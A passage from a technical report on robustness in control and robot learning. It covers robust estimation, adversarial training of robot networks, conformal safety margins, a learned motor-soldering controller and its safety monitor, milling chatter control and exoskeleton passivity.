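| K = 0, which ignores the camera | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The optimal filter becomes the worst of the three, behind a filter that doesn't use the camera at all.

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that, among filters with the lowest possible sensitivity for their accuracy, any gain in accuracy raises sensitivity. The Kalman filter is the most accurate of these filters under the expected noise, and also the most sensitive.

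Their robust filter minimises the ordinary error plus the largest increase that a bounded rise in noise can cause. By their formula, this is the same as a Kalman filter designed for a noisier camera. In a simulated vehicle that follows a path, the nominal noise variance is 0.1, but the chosen robust filter is in effect designed for a variance of about 3.4. The Kalman filter tracks the path better under nominal noise. The robust filter tracks it better when the variance rises to 2.5, as expected, since 2.5 is much closer to 3.4 than to 0.1. The designer has to guess how noisy the camera might get, and a pessimistic guess makes tracking worse under nominal noise.

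The proof assumes that the system is linear, its noise is Gaussian, and the camera's readings are correct on average, so only the spread of the errors changes. A camera knocked out of position violates the last assumption. The theorem also covers only estimation. For the complete loop, Al Makdah and colleagues find the same trade-off numerically and leave a formal account to later work. They also find it with non-Gaussian errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather.

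### Performance against worst-case disturbances

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much performance a controller loses when it is designed to withstand disturbances. The paper adds a second disturbance to the ordinary random noise, chosen by an imagined adversary to raise the control cost, minus a penalty of γ² times the disturbance's squared size. A low γ penalizes large disturbances less, so the best controller is more cautious. As γ grows, the controller approaches the one that is optimal for random noise alone.

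If the cautious controller then runs with random noise alone, it costs more than the ordinary optimum. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this extra cost, and for large γ both shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴. The machine with one state shows the effect. Let the cost be the average of x² + u², with b = 1 and a noise variance of 1. These are again original calculations:

| Controller | Gain k | Extra cost under random noise | Strongest motor the loop tolerates |
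|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.79 | 0 | 2.77 |
| γ = 8 | 0.80 | 0.02% | 2.74 |
| γ = 4 | 0.84 | 0.3% | 2.63 |
| γ = 2 | 1.00 | 6.4% | 2.21 |

Lowering γ from 8 to 4 multiplies the extra cost by about 17, close to the predicted factor of 16. A little protection adds almost no cost, but the extra cost rises steeply as protection increases.

The last column shows why the word "robust" can mislead. Designing against worst-case disturbances raises the gain, which makes the loop more robust to those disturbances but less robust to a motor that is stronger than expected.

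The bounds also indicate which machines lose the most performance in exchange for robustness. The upper bound is small if commands can easily move every combination of the machine's states, and grows if some combination is hard to move. The lower bound is large if disturbances can strongly excite some combination under the ordinary controller. A machine with a weakly controlled joint may therefore have to give up more performance for the same protection. These results require a known linear model and a controller that measures the full state. Lee and colleagues derive similar bounds for estimating the state. For a controller that must both estimate the state and act on it, they rely on numerical experiments, in which poor control and poor sensing together made the trade-off worse.

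### Adversarial training for robots

The theorems describe the best controllers of a given kind, but neural networks are trained imperfectly, so experiments on them can't distinguish an unavoidable trade-off from the effects of a poor training method. Experience with adversarial training suggests that both contributed substantially to the early results.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tried adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs, on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network interprets the person's gestures from camera images, and another maps a laser rangefinder scan to one of seven movements.

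For the second network, they trained against whole sets of scans and proved that the trained network never chooses to drive forwards for any scan in those sets. At the mildest level, the sets contained scans in which at least three neighbouring laser rays measured less than 20 cm. At the middle level, one ray under 20 cm was enough. The strictest level also allowed a wider range of values for the other rays. They then ran each network through seven physical scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

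| Training | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Mildest level | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Middle level | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Strictest level | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network completed every scenario, but an altered scan could make it drive forwards with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks were provably immune to that error but drove worse. At the mild and middle levels, failures occurred only while the robot was driving forwards, in situations close to those where it provably never does so. This fits a theorem in the same work, which predicts that errors will cluster just outside the protected sets.

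The test covered only seven scenarios. The proof covers single decisions but not the robot's motion, and the robot can still hit something while turning or coasting. The strictest network reached only 57.3 percent accuracy on its training data, so it may have been too small for what it had to learn.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility among others. They trained 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, newer architectures and better training methods. On the laser task, a network about 16 times the size gained a few points at most. It reached 78.7 percent at the mildest level, still below the 80 percent that a usable robot seemed to need in the physical tests.

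The gesture task gave a more hopeful result, though Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain by an order of magnitude. Their largest vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 85.9 percent on new images after standard training. After an advanced form of adversarial training, it scored 88.9 percent on new images, and its accuracy on altered validation images rose from 20.8 to 89.7 percent. The difference on new images is about the size of the variation between training runs, so this model shows no sign of a loss. A much smaller transformer with standard training reached 94.1 percent on new images but misclassified almost every altered one.

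Their driving task separates robustness to altered pixels from robustness to new conditions. The networks learned to steer from images recorded in summer and winter, then drove in simulation in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for the worst small change to each pixel, made every architecture worse in the conditions missing from the training data, especially in autumn.

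More recent robot policies lose far less. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, attack vision-language-action models with adversarial patches, which are printed or simulated patterns designed to disrupt the robot's vision. The table gives success rates on one group of simulated tabletop tasks, with patches in view of both cameras:

| Policy | No attack | Original patches | Patches redesigned for this policy |
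|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |

Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the loss of 0.8 points without an attack could be due to chance. On a group of longer tasks, the loss without an attack was 0.6 points, but the redesigned patches cut the trained policy's success from 85.2 to 43.8 percent.

The protection also depends heavily on the kind of attack. With an older model, Zhang and colleagues found that training against one type of patch raised the model's success rate under that attack from 0 to 60.4 percent, but only from 0 to 2.8 percent under an attack that disrupts the model's attention to meaningful parts of the image. A different training recipe gave more than 70 percent under both attacks, with almost no loss in ordinary conditions. The loss of ordinary performance from adversarial training was therefore partly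 due to the methods and networks of 2021. The protection remains narrow, however, and a test against the attack used in training would not reveal this.

### Bounding distribution shift with feedback

Other researchers seek guarantees that combine two senses of robustness. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) starts with a policy that works on a known nominal system and adds a second layer of feedback that keeps the real machine's behaviour close to the nominal behaviour. This layer follows the design of L1 adaptive control, in which a fast estimator calculates how the machine departs from its model and a low-pass filter limits the correction to frequencies the motors can safely apply.

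Because the disturbances are random, the state at any time has a probability distribution, and the new guarantee covers that distribution. Gahlawat and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance between the real and nominal distributions, which is the least average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other. The bound holds at every moment, including just after the start, so the possible distributions form a tube around the nominal ones. In the distributionally robust objective, the designer picks the size of the shift and trains for it, whereas the feedback here is meant to keep the shift within a certain size.

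The machine with one state shows why feedback can do this. If the motor's strength falls from 1 to 0.5, the standard deviation of x rises from 1.40 to 3.20 with k = 0.5, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 with k = 1.2. For normal distributions with the same mean, the root-mean-square version of the Wasserstein distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so the same fault causes a shift of 1.80 in the first loop and 0.25 in the second.

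A bound on the shift also limits the probability of contact with a person. Suppose the nominal arm always stays at least 0.5 m from a person, and the real distribution is within 0.05 m of the nominal one in the root-mean-square sense. Then the probability that the real arm is in contact with the person at any given moment is at most (0.05/0.5)² = 1 percent. This bound applies to each moment separately, so the probability of contact at some point during a long run can be higher.

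The method needs a nominal model, a policy that already controls the nominal system well, and a machine that can be described by a stochastic differential equation (an equation of motion with continuous random noise). Unlike worst-case methods, it can handle noise with no maximum size. Gahlawat and colleagues note that L1 adaptive control has flown on a subscale NASA aircraft and a Learjet. Those flights support the older method but are little evidence for the new bound. Because the tube surrounds the nominal behaviour, it gives no protection against a bad policy, and the real robot will stay close to the nominal path even if that path leads into a wall.

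### Safety margins that change the data

A barrier filter needs a bound on the model's error, and engineers often have to estimate it from data. Conformal prediction does this with few assumptions. The engineer runs the controller many times and records the largest model error in each run. With 99 runs, the largest error in a new run will be no greater than the 90th smallest recorded value with at least 90 percent probability, if the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

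*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that using this bound as the filter's margin breaks the condition the bound depends on. The filter's corrections then move the system to states where the model may be less accurate.

Their example is deliberately extreme. A model predicts that a command u changes the state x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so commands move x in the opposite direction from the prediction. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and each run starts between 0 and 1. During data collection, the controller always issues the command −0.3, which moves x away from the edge at 0, so every run is safe. For runs lasting two units of time, the 90 percent error bound is 1.34.

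With this margin, the filter requires a command of about 1.09 at x = 0.5, because the model predicts that a positive command will move x away from the edge. The command actually moves x towards the edge, and the model's error is now 2.72, twice the margin that was supposed to cover it. Adding the margin has made every run leave the safe set, when none did before.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues renew the margin in episodes instead:

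1. They run the controller with the current margin r and compute a new error bound q from those runs.
2. They bound how much the largest error in a run can change when the margin changes. If the margin moves by some amount, the error moves by at most κ times that amount.
3. They choose the smallest new margin r′ that covers both: r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

For example, let r = 1 and κ = 0.2. If the new data give q = 0.6, the margin falls to 0.67 rather than 0.6, because the change of 0.33 could itself add 0.07 to the error. If the data give q = 1.4, the margin rises to 1.5.

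The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ in the collected data, at least a fraction 1 − α of the next episode's runs will be safe. For 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of runs are safe, the formula requires at least 150 runs per episode. With exactly 150, the bound is the largest error in any of those runs.

The simple update requires κ below 1, and the proof that the margin settles near a fixed value requires κ below one third. With κ = 0.2, the distance to that value at least halves in each episode, apart from errors in estimating q. But the κ given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it may exceed both limits on long tasks. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, which adds another possible source of error.

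The method also assumes that the starting states come from the same distribution in every episode and that the machine itself does not change. It therefore handles the shift that the controller causes, but not a worn gearbox or a new kind of part. The dynamics, the model and the controller must all respond smoothly, and the motors must be strong enough to satisfy the barrier condition with the chosen margin. The first controller needs no guarantee, so the first 150 runs may be unsafe.

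The same procedure works with a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from a target and must shrink over time. The guarantee then concerns stability instead of safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set up the two controllers separately. A machine that must both settle at its target and stay away from a person would need a single command that satisfies both conditions, and near the person there may be no such command.

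## What does robustness mean on a production line?

Manufacturers had their own idea of robustness long before neural networks controlled robots. From the 1950s on, the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi developed robust design, the practice of choosing the settings of a product or process so that quality varies little when materials and conditions vary. He separated control factors, which the manufacturer sets, from noise factors, such as humidity or differences between batches. A manufacturer can hold noise factors steady in an experiment, but not in daily production.

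The method searches for control settings that reduce the effect of the noise. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a station solders joints that should be 1.0 mm high on circuit boards that arrive either cold or warm.

| Setting | Height on a cold board | Height on a warm board | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot iron, short contact | 0.80 mm | 1.20 mm | 0.0400 mm² |
| Cooler iron, long contact | 1.05 mm | 1.15 mm | 0.0125 mm² |
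| Cooler iron, long contact, less solder | 0.95 mm | 1.05 mm | 0.0025 mm² |

The first setting gives the correct joint height on average, but the heights differ by 0.4 mm. The second makes every joint too high, but the heights differ by only 0.1 mm, and the engineer can correct the average by feeding less solder. The boards still arrive cold or warm, but their temperature now has little effect on joint height.

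Taguchi expressed the cost of variation as a loss that grows with the square of the distance from the target m:

L = k·(y − m)²

Here y is the measured value and k converts the error into money. If a joint that is 0.2 mm off costs 4 euros, k is 100, and the average loss per joint is 4, 1.25 and 0.25 euros for the three settings. An inspector who accepts anything within 0.25 mm of the target would pass all six joints and see no difference between the settings.

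This robustness claim concerns the average deviation from a target over the noise conditions the engineer tried. Like domain randomisation, it gives little weight to rare conditions and none to those missing from the experiment.

Factories need this kind of robustness because faults and delays at one station affect the whole production line. If each of 20 stations handles 99.4 percent of its units correctly, only about 89 percent of products reach the end without a fault. A line also can't run faster than its slowest station, so a station that usually takes 140 seconds but sometimes takes 200 delays the stations around it. Each station also needs parts to arrive in nearly the same condition every time. A robot that seats one cable in ten badly is useless on such a line, even if its joints always settle and it never touches anyone.

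### A learned controller on a motor line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few learned controllers that have worked for hours on a live production line. All five authors work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and tested the controller in the company's factory in Pohang.

The station solders three power cables to the circuit board of an electric motor. A person used to do this step, although machines already did most of the other work on the line. The motors lie on a table at random angles, the positions of the holes in the board vary, and the cables bend. Each cable tip has only 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance in its hole, and depth cameras measure thin or shiny parts poorly.

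A conventional program, called a task scheduler, decides the order of the steps, and the robot's two arms follow scripted motions wherever the work is the same every time. Neural networks handle three steps:

1. **Picking up the motor.** A network looks at the image from a wrist camera, with everything except one motor blacked out, and predicts the movement that would bring the gripper to the right position. The arm moves, and the network predicts again until the remaining correction is below 0.5 cm and 0.5 degrees. A scripted motion then lowers the gripper and closes it.
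2. **Inserting each cable.** A second network, trained on human demonstrations, guides the cable using the position of the target hole and a small image around it. It issues commands 20 times a second and also estimates the probability that the cable is fully in. The scheduler ends the step when this estimate passes 0.95.
3. **Bringing the soldering iron to the joint.** This works in the same way as the insertion.

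A load sensor under the motor detects when a cable is stuck, which the cameras often cannot do. The robot then pulls the cable back a random distance of 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again.

The training data amounted to about 8 minutes for picking up motors, 20 for inserting cables and 4 for soldering, including a few corrections collected with DAgger. Another 9 minutes of data trained a hole-finding network used for both insertion and soldering. The total was only about 41 minutes, but Kim and colleagues also spent more than a year developing the system and fitting it into the line. They tried reinforcement learning on the real robot but gave it up, partly because its exploratory movements kept damaging the soldering iron and the cable tips.

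Much of the system's robustness comes from outside the networks. A lamp keeps the light on the worktable steady, and a holder positions the cables. Picking up every motor at the same angle reduces variation in the hole positions for later steps. Cropping the images removes earlier solder joints and scorch marks, which had interfered with a previous version. In Taguchi's terms, the designers removed several noise factors and left the networks to handle those they could not remove.

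### What the 99.4 percent means

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes and completed 322 of 324 cable operations, three per motor. Kim and colleagues' abstract reports this as a 99.4 percent pass rate on "product-level" quality tests, but that is the rate per operation. Both failed joints were on black cables, and each motor has only one black cable, so the failures affected two motors. The other 106 motors, or 98.1 percent, needed no repair. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and fixed each in about 47 seconds.

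Two failures are also too few to pin down the rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.2 percent per operation, or 0.2 to 6.5 percent per motor. At the same pace, that could mean anything from one repair every two or three eight-hour shifts to 11 repairs per shift. Even this range assumes that failures are independent and that other days resemble this one. A single five-hour run is weak evidence of how the system would perform with a new batch of cables or a worn gripper.

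The running time leaves out three stoppages. The solder feeder jammed once, and an operator twice forgot to load cables. Recovery took about 5 minutes for the jam and 16 seconds for each missing cable, so excluding them hardly changes the production rate. The robot also abandoned about three insertions, threw the cable away and succeeded with a new one. Counting these as successes is reasonable if the goal is finished motors, but the learned controller's own success rate was below 99.4 percent.

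Excluding pauses and slowdowns for people nearby, the robot took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Over the full 5 hours and 10 minutes, it made 108 motors, or one every 172 seconds. At that pace it would make about 167 in an eight-hour shift. An experienced worker who rests for ten minutes in every hour, as Korean law requires, would make about 170.

The robot's advantage over the workers is therefore more consistent cycle times rather than speed. Workers sometimes need more than three minutes when they correct a mistake. The robot also frees the operator to run another machine and test finished motors at the same time. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise the output of this production stage by 81 to 99 percent, and of the whole process by about 5 percent.

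Fifty people, including Neuromeka employees, looked at six soldered motors and picked the two with the best-looking joints, without knowing who or what had made them. The robot's two motors received 78 of the 100 votes, compared with about 33 expected by chance. This is strong evidence that people preferred the robot's joints among these six motors, but weak evidence that the robot consistently makes better-looking joints, because it soldered only two of the motors.

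Both failures began when a cable tip caught on the edge of its hole. The robot kept pushing, the cable bent and then snapped into the hole, and both the cable and the gripper shook. While the cable was briefly fully inserted, the network's success estimate passed the threshold and the scheduler ended the step. The cable then settled only partly inserted and later came loose.

The movement had nearly worked, but it stopped because the network signalled success too early. During development, Kim and colleagues had corrected the opposite error, in which the network failed to detect a finished insertion, by adding demonstrations of cables resting fully in the hole. After the factory run, they changed the rule so that the success signal must last for half a second. In later tests, the new rule caught every early stop they provoked.

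They added it as part of a wider set of checks for eight kinds of fault, and tested each check in 60 trials that mixed normal and faulty conditions. Most checks detected nearly all the faults, but the one for failed solder joints caught only 78 percent, so people still have to inspect the motors.

### Narrow controllers and general models

Kim and colleagues also compared their controllers with π0.5, a general vision-language-action model trained on a wide range of robot data. They fine-tuned π0.5 for the three tasks with the same small amount of data and ran 150 trials per task with each method. Their controllers succeeded in more than 99 percent of trials on every task, or at most one failure in 150. π0.5 did worse, and on cable insertion it also did worse than a conventional program that located the cable and hole in the images and computed the movement with a fixed formula.

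The general model reliably reached the motor but often gripped it at the wrong angle, which makes the later steps harder. In another test, the researchers trained each method on ten demonstrations of soldering at one hole, then asked it to solder at a different one. Their own controller came closer to the new hole because it receives the hole's position as an input. Changing the written instruction had no effect on the general model. In simulations by Fei and colleagues, models likewise carried out the original task after the request had changed.

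The comparison favours narrow controllers in some ways. Kim and colleagues had redesigned their system several times for this station, and general models often receive hours of data for a new task rather than minutes. The result therefore applies to precise work with little data, but a factory that has to set up a new station quickly faces those conditions.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) looks at the same question across the whole field. Robotic foundation models, such as π0.5, are models that engineers can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra work. Kube, who works at Siemens, and his co-authors drew up 149 criteria for industrial use, covering the models and the tools and support around them, and judged 324 models against every criterion. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well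 in only one or two areas.

A language model helped make these decisions, and the researchers checked it against expert judgements. They describe the process as conservative, so some models may have failed a criterion only because their developers had not written about it. A count of criteria is also a rough measure, since a factory needs some features but can do without others. Still, the motor line fits Kube and colleagues' conclusion that progress depends less on benchmark scores than on building in safety, fast enough computation, reliable perception and affordable integration. At Neuromeka, engineers supplied most of these by hand, around small networks that could each do one task.

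### The learned safety monitor

The robot had no fence around it, and workers walked up to it every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away motors. The quality figures don't measure the workers' safety, which depended on a separate system.

A laser scanner in the corner of the station measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which 5 cm cubes of space contain an obstacle. The stop zone covers the robot's active workspace, and a slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the edge of the table. If obstacles fill more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone, the robot stops. If only the slow-down zone exceeds this threshold, the robot slows to 70 percent of its normal speed. In a zone of one cubic metre, 0.1 percent is eight cubes. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses 0.3 m in less than 0.2 seconds, which leaves time for about two updates.

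Kim and colleagues trained the network on simulated scans in which moving boxes stood in for people. They added about seven minutes of real scans, recorded with nobody near the robot, and labelled them all as free of obstacles. The network could therefore use the real scans to learn when not to raise an alarm, but it learned about people only from the simulated boxes.

They chose a learned monitor largely to avoid unnecessary stops. When they replayed recordings from the production of ten motors, their monitor added 9 percent to the production time, compared with 23 percent for a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table. They also calculated that at the reduced speed, 70 percent of normal, the moving arm would carry at most 0.295 joules. This is below the limit they used for a hand, 0.49 joules, but well above the 0.11 joules for a face. They consider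 contact with the head unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down to look at a joint would bring their face into that range. Slowing to 43 percent of normal speed would meet the limit for the face as well.

None of these analyses measures how often the network misses a person, which is the figure a safety claim would need most. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a "factory-validated research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system". The run gives much better evidence that the robot can make motors than that people can safely stand near it. However, the station has a simple fallback, because a soldering robot can usually stop without harming anyone.

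### Where stability comes first

In machining, a stability failure can ruin the part directly. A milling machine cuts metal with a spinning tool that has several teeth. If the tool vibrates, each tooth leaves a wavy surface, and the next tooth cuts into those waves. The chip thickness then varies, so the cutting force does too, which can make the tool vibrate more. Engineers call this self-excited vibration "chatter". It spoils the surface, wears out the tool and can damage the machine.

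Nobody designed this feedback loop, but the mathematics of stability applies to it all the same. In one direction, a simple model is

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = −κ·(x(t) − x(t − τ))

The left side describes the tool as a mass m with damping c and stiffness k, and x is its displacement. On the right, τ is the time between successive teeth, so x(t − τ) is where the tool was when the previous tooth cut the same spot. The number κ is the extra cutting force per metre of extra chip thickness, and it is proportional to the depth of cut. With four teeth at 3,000 revolutions per minute, τ is 5 milliseconds.

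The delay makes the limit on κ depend on spindle speed. The table gives this limit for a tool with a mass of 20 kg, damping of 1,200 N·s/m and stiffness of 7.2 million N/m. These tool values come from a simulation in Paul (2026), *A vibration control method for chatter mitigation in milling process*, but the limits were calculated for this report using the simpler equation above.

| Spindle speed (revolutions per minute) | Largest κ without chatter, as a share of the tool's stiffness |
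|---|---|
| 1,500 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 10.5% |
| 3,000 | 25% |

At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the machine can cut about four times as deep without chatter as it can at 2,000. A plot of this depth limit against spindle speed, called a stability lobe diagram, has a row of peaks and valleys. *Milling Stability Prediction Considering Axial Geometric Contact Effects* explains that machinists use the diagram to pick combinations of speed and depth that avoid chatter.

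If a machinist works at 3,000 revolutions per minute with κ at 20 percent of the tool's stiffness, the cutting force can rise by a factor of about 1.25 before chatter starts. This factor is a gain margin in the usual sense. A harder alloy or a blunt tool that raises the force by 30 percent makes the process unstable. Taguchi's approach is a poor guide here if the experiment stays on one side of the limit, because small variation between parts doesn't show that the process is far from it. Below the limit, vibrations die out and the parts look fine. Just above it, the vibrations grow until something else limits them, such as a tooth jumping out of the metal.

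Learning can help in two ways. One is to find the limit while the machine is cutting. *Machine Learning-based Online Stability Lobe Diagram Estimation* (2025) describes a controller that estimates the diagram from sensor data and adjusts the spindle speed to keep the process stable. The estimate has to be good because, according to the table, a change from 1,500 to 2,000 revolutions per minute would cut the permitted depth by three quarters.

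The other is to apply forces that oppose the vibration. Paul simulates a moving mass on the spindle that applies these forces to the tool. The main controller uses sliding mode control, which drives the tool towards a combination of position and speed from which the vibration dies out. A network trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction of at most 120 newtons. The table gives the reduction in mean squared vibration compared with no control.

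| Controller | Feed direction | Normal direction |
|---|---|---|
| PID, a standard industrial controller | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Sliding mode control alone | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Sliding mode control with the learned correction | 86.3% | 87.1% |

Paul then varied the properties of the tool, the cutting force and the damper at random by up to 10 percent in 50 runs. With the learned correction, the worst run in the feed direction had a mean squared vibration of 0.087, compared with 0.286 for PID and 0.382 without control under nominal conditions.

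Paul also proves that the vibration stays bounded with any learned correction, as long as the correction never exceeds its limit. As with a safety filter, nobody has to analyse the network. But the proof also assumes a fixed maximum for all the forces missing from the controller's model, which must be below 230 newtons with Paul's settings. If the real tool is 10 percent stiffer than in the model, the missing force reaches 230 newtons once the tool is about 0.3 mm out of place, so the guarantee holds only while the vibration is already small.

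The percentages also compare vibration at only one spindle speed. They do not measure the stability margin, which is how much deeper the machine could cut before chatter returns. Sliding mode control alone has the same kind of proof as the full controller but reduced vibration less than PID did, so a proof that vibration stays bounded does not guarantee a good surface.

Paul's study was entirely in simulation, without sensor noise, actuator delay or tool wear, which Paul lists as open problems. Controllers that don't use learning are further along in testing. In *Milling Chatter Control in Low Immersion Condition*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested an electromagnetic actuator near the cutting tool in real machining experiments. They designed its controller around the hardware's limits, including a maximum current of 8 amperes and an amplifier that works only up to 1,500 Hz.

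Ozsoy, Sims and Ozturk (2026) warn in *Robust active control of milling chatter under actuator constraints* that a controller performs worse and may become unstable if it commands more force than its actuator can deliver. They therefore limit the force it may command at each spindle speed. Paul's formula caps the learned correction, but another part of the command grows with the vibration and has no cap. On a real machine, the actuator could reach its force limit when the vibration is largest.

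## What does robustness mean for a robot that touches or supports a patient?

A lower-limb exoskeleton is a powered frame strapped to the legs, and the person wearing it is part of the plant. The leg's mass, the stiffness of its joints and the pull of its muscles all affect how far a motor command moves the frame. The exoskeleton therefore cannot treat its wearer as an obstacle, as the soldering robot could treat every person nearby.

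No nominal model fits every patient. After a spinal cord injury both legs may hang limp, while after a stroke one leg may be stiff and the other healthy. The same patient also changes during use. Muscles tire over a training session, and a spasm can stiffen a leg in a fraction of a second. Engineers can't measure the stability margin by making the loop unstable, as they could with the pendulum.

Suppose that a robot holds a patient's lower leg and yields to it. At each step, it measures the force from the leg and moves 1 mm in that direction for every newton. If the leg acts like a spring with a stiffness of K newtons per metre, a deviation x from its resting position produces a force K·x back towards that position, so

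xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 0.001·K)·xₖ

With relaxed muscles and K = 500, the deviation halves at every step. If the muscles tense and K rises to 2,500, the same controller multiplies the deviation by −1.5 at every step, so 2 mm becomes 3 mm on the other side, then 4.5 mm back on the first side. An ordinary stability margin would help only if the engineer knew how stiff the worst spasm could make the leg.

### Counting energy

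Coupled stability means that the robot and the person stay stable when they are connected. Engineers can achieve it without knowing the leg's stiffness by keeping account of energy. Let F be the force that the robot exerts on the person and v the velocity of the point of contact, so that F·v is the power flowing into the person. The robot is passive if, for every possible motion and every time t,

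∫₀ᵗ F·v dt′ ≤ E₀

where E₀ is the energy stored in the robot at the start. A passive robot never gives out more energy than it started with plus what it has received. The same definition applies to the person, with the sign of F reversed.

If the robot and the patient's leg are both passive, the total energy stored in the two can never exceed its starting value. A growing oscillation would need more and more energy, so it cannot occur. This argument works for a leg of any mass and stiffness, whereas the small-gain condition limits how large the model error can be.

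The yielding robot becomes unstable with a stiff leg because it sets its speed from each force measurement and keeps that speed for a whole step while the force changes. It always moves the way the leg pushes it, as a damper does. If it also adjusted its speed continuously to the force, it would be a passive damper, and no spring could make it unstable.

A virtual wall shows how much energy this delay creates. The wall is a software limit, for instance one that stops a knee from straightening too far. Every T seconds the controller measures how far the leg has passed the limit, multiplies that distance by a stiffness K, and pushes back with the resulting force until the next measurement. Suppose K is 1,000 N/m, T is 10 ms, and the leg moves 1 cm into the wall and out again at 0.1 m/s. Because the force lags behind the position, it is too weak on the way in, where the leg puts in only 0.045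 joules, and too strong on the way out, where the wall returns 0.055 joules. A real spring of the same stiffness would take in and return 0.05 joules.

On average, the force is wrong by K·v·T/2, or 0.5 newtons here. Physical damping b in the joint resists the motion with a force b·v. It removes more energy than the sampling adds if

b > K·T/2

At a wall stiffness K of 1,000 N/m, a sampling period T of 1 ms therefore requires damping of at least 0.5 N·s/m, and a period of 10 ms requires at least 5 N·s/m. Colgate and Schenkel proved in the 1990s that the same condition covers every motion, not just motion at constant speed. The mechanism itself has to provide this damping. If the software also simulates damping B, the requirement rises to K·T/2 + |B|. To make the wall stiffer, a designer has to sample faster or add friction that the patient feels at every step.

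### Muscles and motors both add energy

The obvious objection is that people aren't passive. Muscles turn chemical energy into motion, and nobody could walk otherwise.

The usual reply is to separate the force that a person intends from the leg's reaction to being moved. An intended push does not depend on the robot's motion, so it acts as an outside disturbance, and a stable loop with some damping has a bounded response to it. Only the reaction has to be passive. A spasm can violate this condition without making the robot unstable. If a leg's stiffness jumps from 500 to 2,500 N/m while the leg is 2 cm from rest, the muscles add ½ × 2,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 joules. A single jump like this gives a passive robot a jolt of known size, and the motion then dies down.

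Reflexes are harder to dismiss, because they respond to the robot's motion after a delay. Suppose a stretch reflex adds a stiffness of 200 N/m but acts 50 ms late. If the leg oscillates at five cycles per second, the force arrives a quarter of a cycle late and pushes the leg in the direction it is already moving. This is equivalent to a damping of −6.4 N·s/m. If the rest of the leg provides less damping than this reflex removes, the person adds energy in every cycle, and even a passive robot may not stop the oscillation. After a stroke or spinal cord injury, some people develop clonus, a rhythmic jerking at roughly this frequency. The assumption that the person is passive is therefore weakest for some of the patients whom rehabilitation exoskeletons are meant to help.

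Passivity also limits how much a robot can assist a patient. A spring in an exoskeleton can store energy in one part of a stride and return it in another, but a passive device can't add energy from a battery to lift a weak leg thousands of times a day.

Designers can relax the rule in two ways. One is to give the robot an energy budget, often called an energy tank. Suppose software allows an exoskeleton to deliver 10 joules per stride, enough for a torque of 18 N·m through half a radian. An oscillation that draws 4 joules per cycle at five cycles per second would empty the tank in half a second, after which the controller may only absorb energy. As with a safety filter, the limit holds whatever a neural network commands. However, withdrawing support mid-step is also dangerous.

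The alternative is to rely on the patient's own damping. If every intended user's leg provides at least 4 N·s/m of damping, the robot can act as a damping of −3 N·s/m and the pair will still lose energy. This allows the robot to help more strongly, but the guarantee does not cover a patient whose reflexes cancel the leg's damping. Neither method limits position, and a passive robot can still lock a knee while its wearer falls.

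### A hip exoskeleton trained without people

Learned exoskeleton controllers have so far relied on a different kind of evidence. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller entirely in simulation, then used it on a 3.2 kg hip exoskeleton that produces up to 18 N·m of torque.

Three neural networks learned together. One made a virtual body imitate recordings of one person walking, running and climbing stairs, with ten seconds of each activity. Another activated the body's 208 muscles to produce the movement. The third controlled the exoskeleton and earned more reward when the muscles worked less, as long as the body kept its balance and followed the recording. The simulator randomly varied the device's mass, friction and sensor delay, and the strength of the leg muscles. Training took eight hours on one graphics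 processor. On the real device, the third network reads the angle and speed of each thigh and updates the torque 100 times a second, with no adjustment for the wearer.

Eleven able-bodied adults aged 22 to 34 tried it, eight in each activity. Luo, Jiang and colleagues measured how much energy they used during the last two minutes of each five-minute bout.

| Activity | Without exoskeleton (W/kg) | With assistance (W/kg) | Average reduction | Range across participants |
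|---|---|---|---|---|
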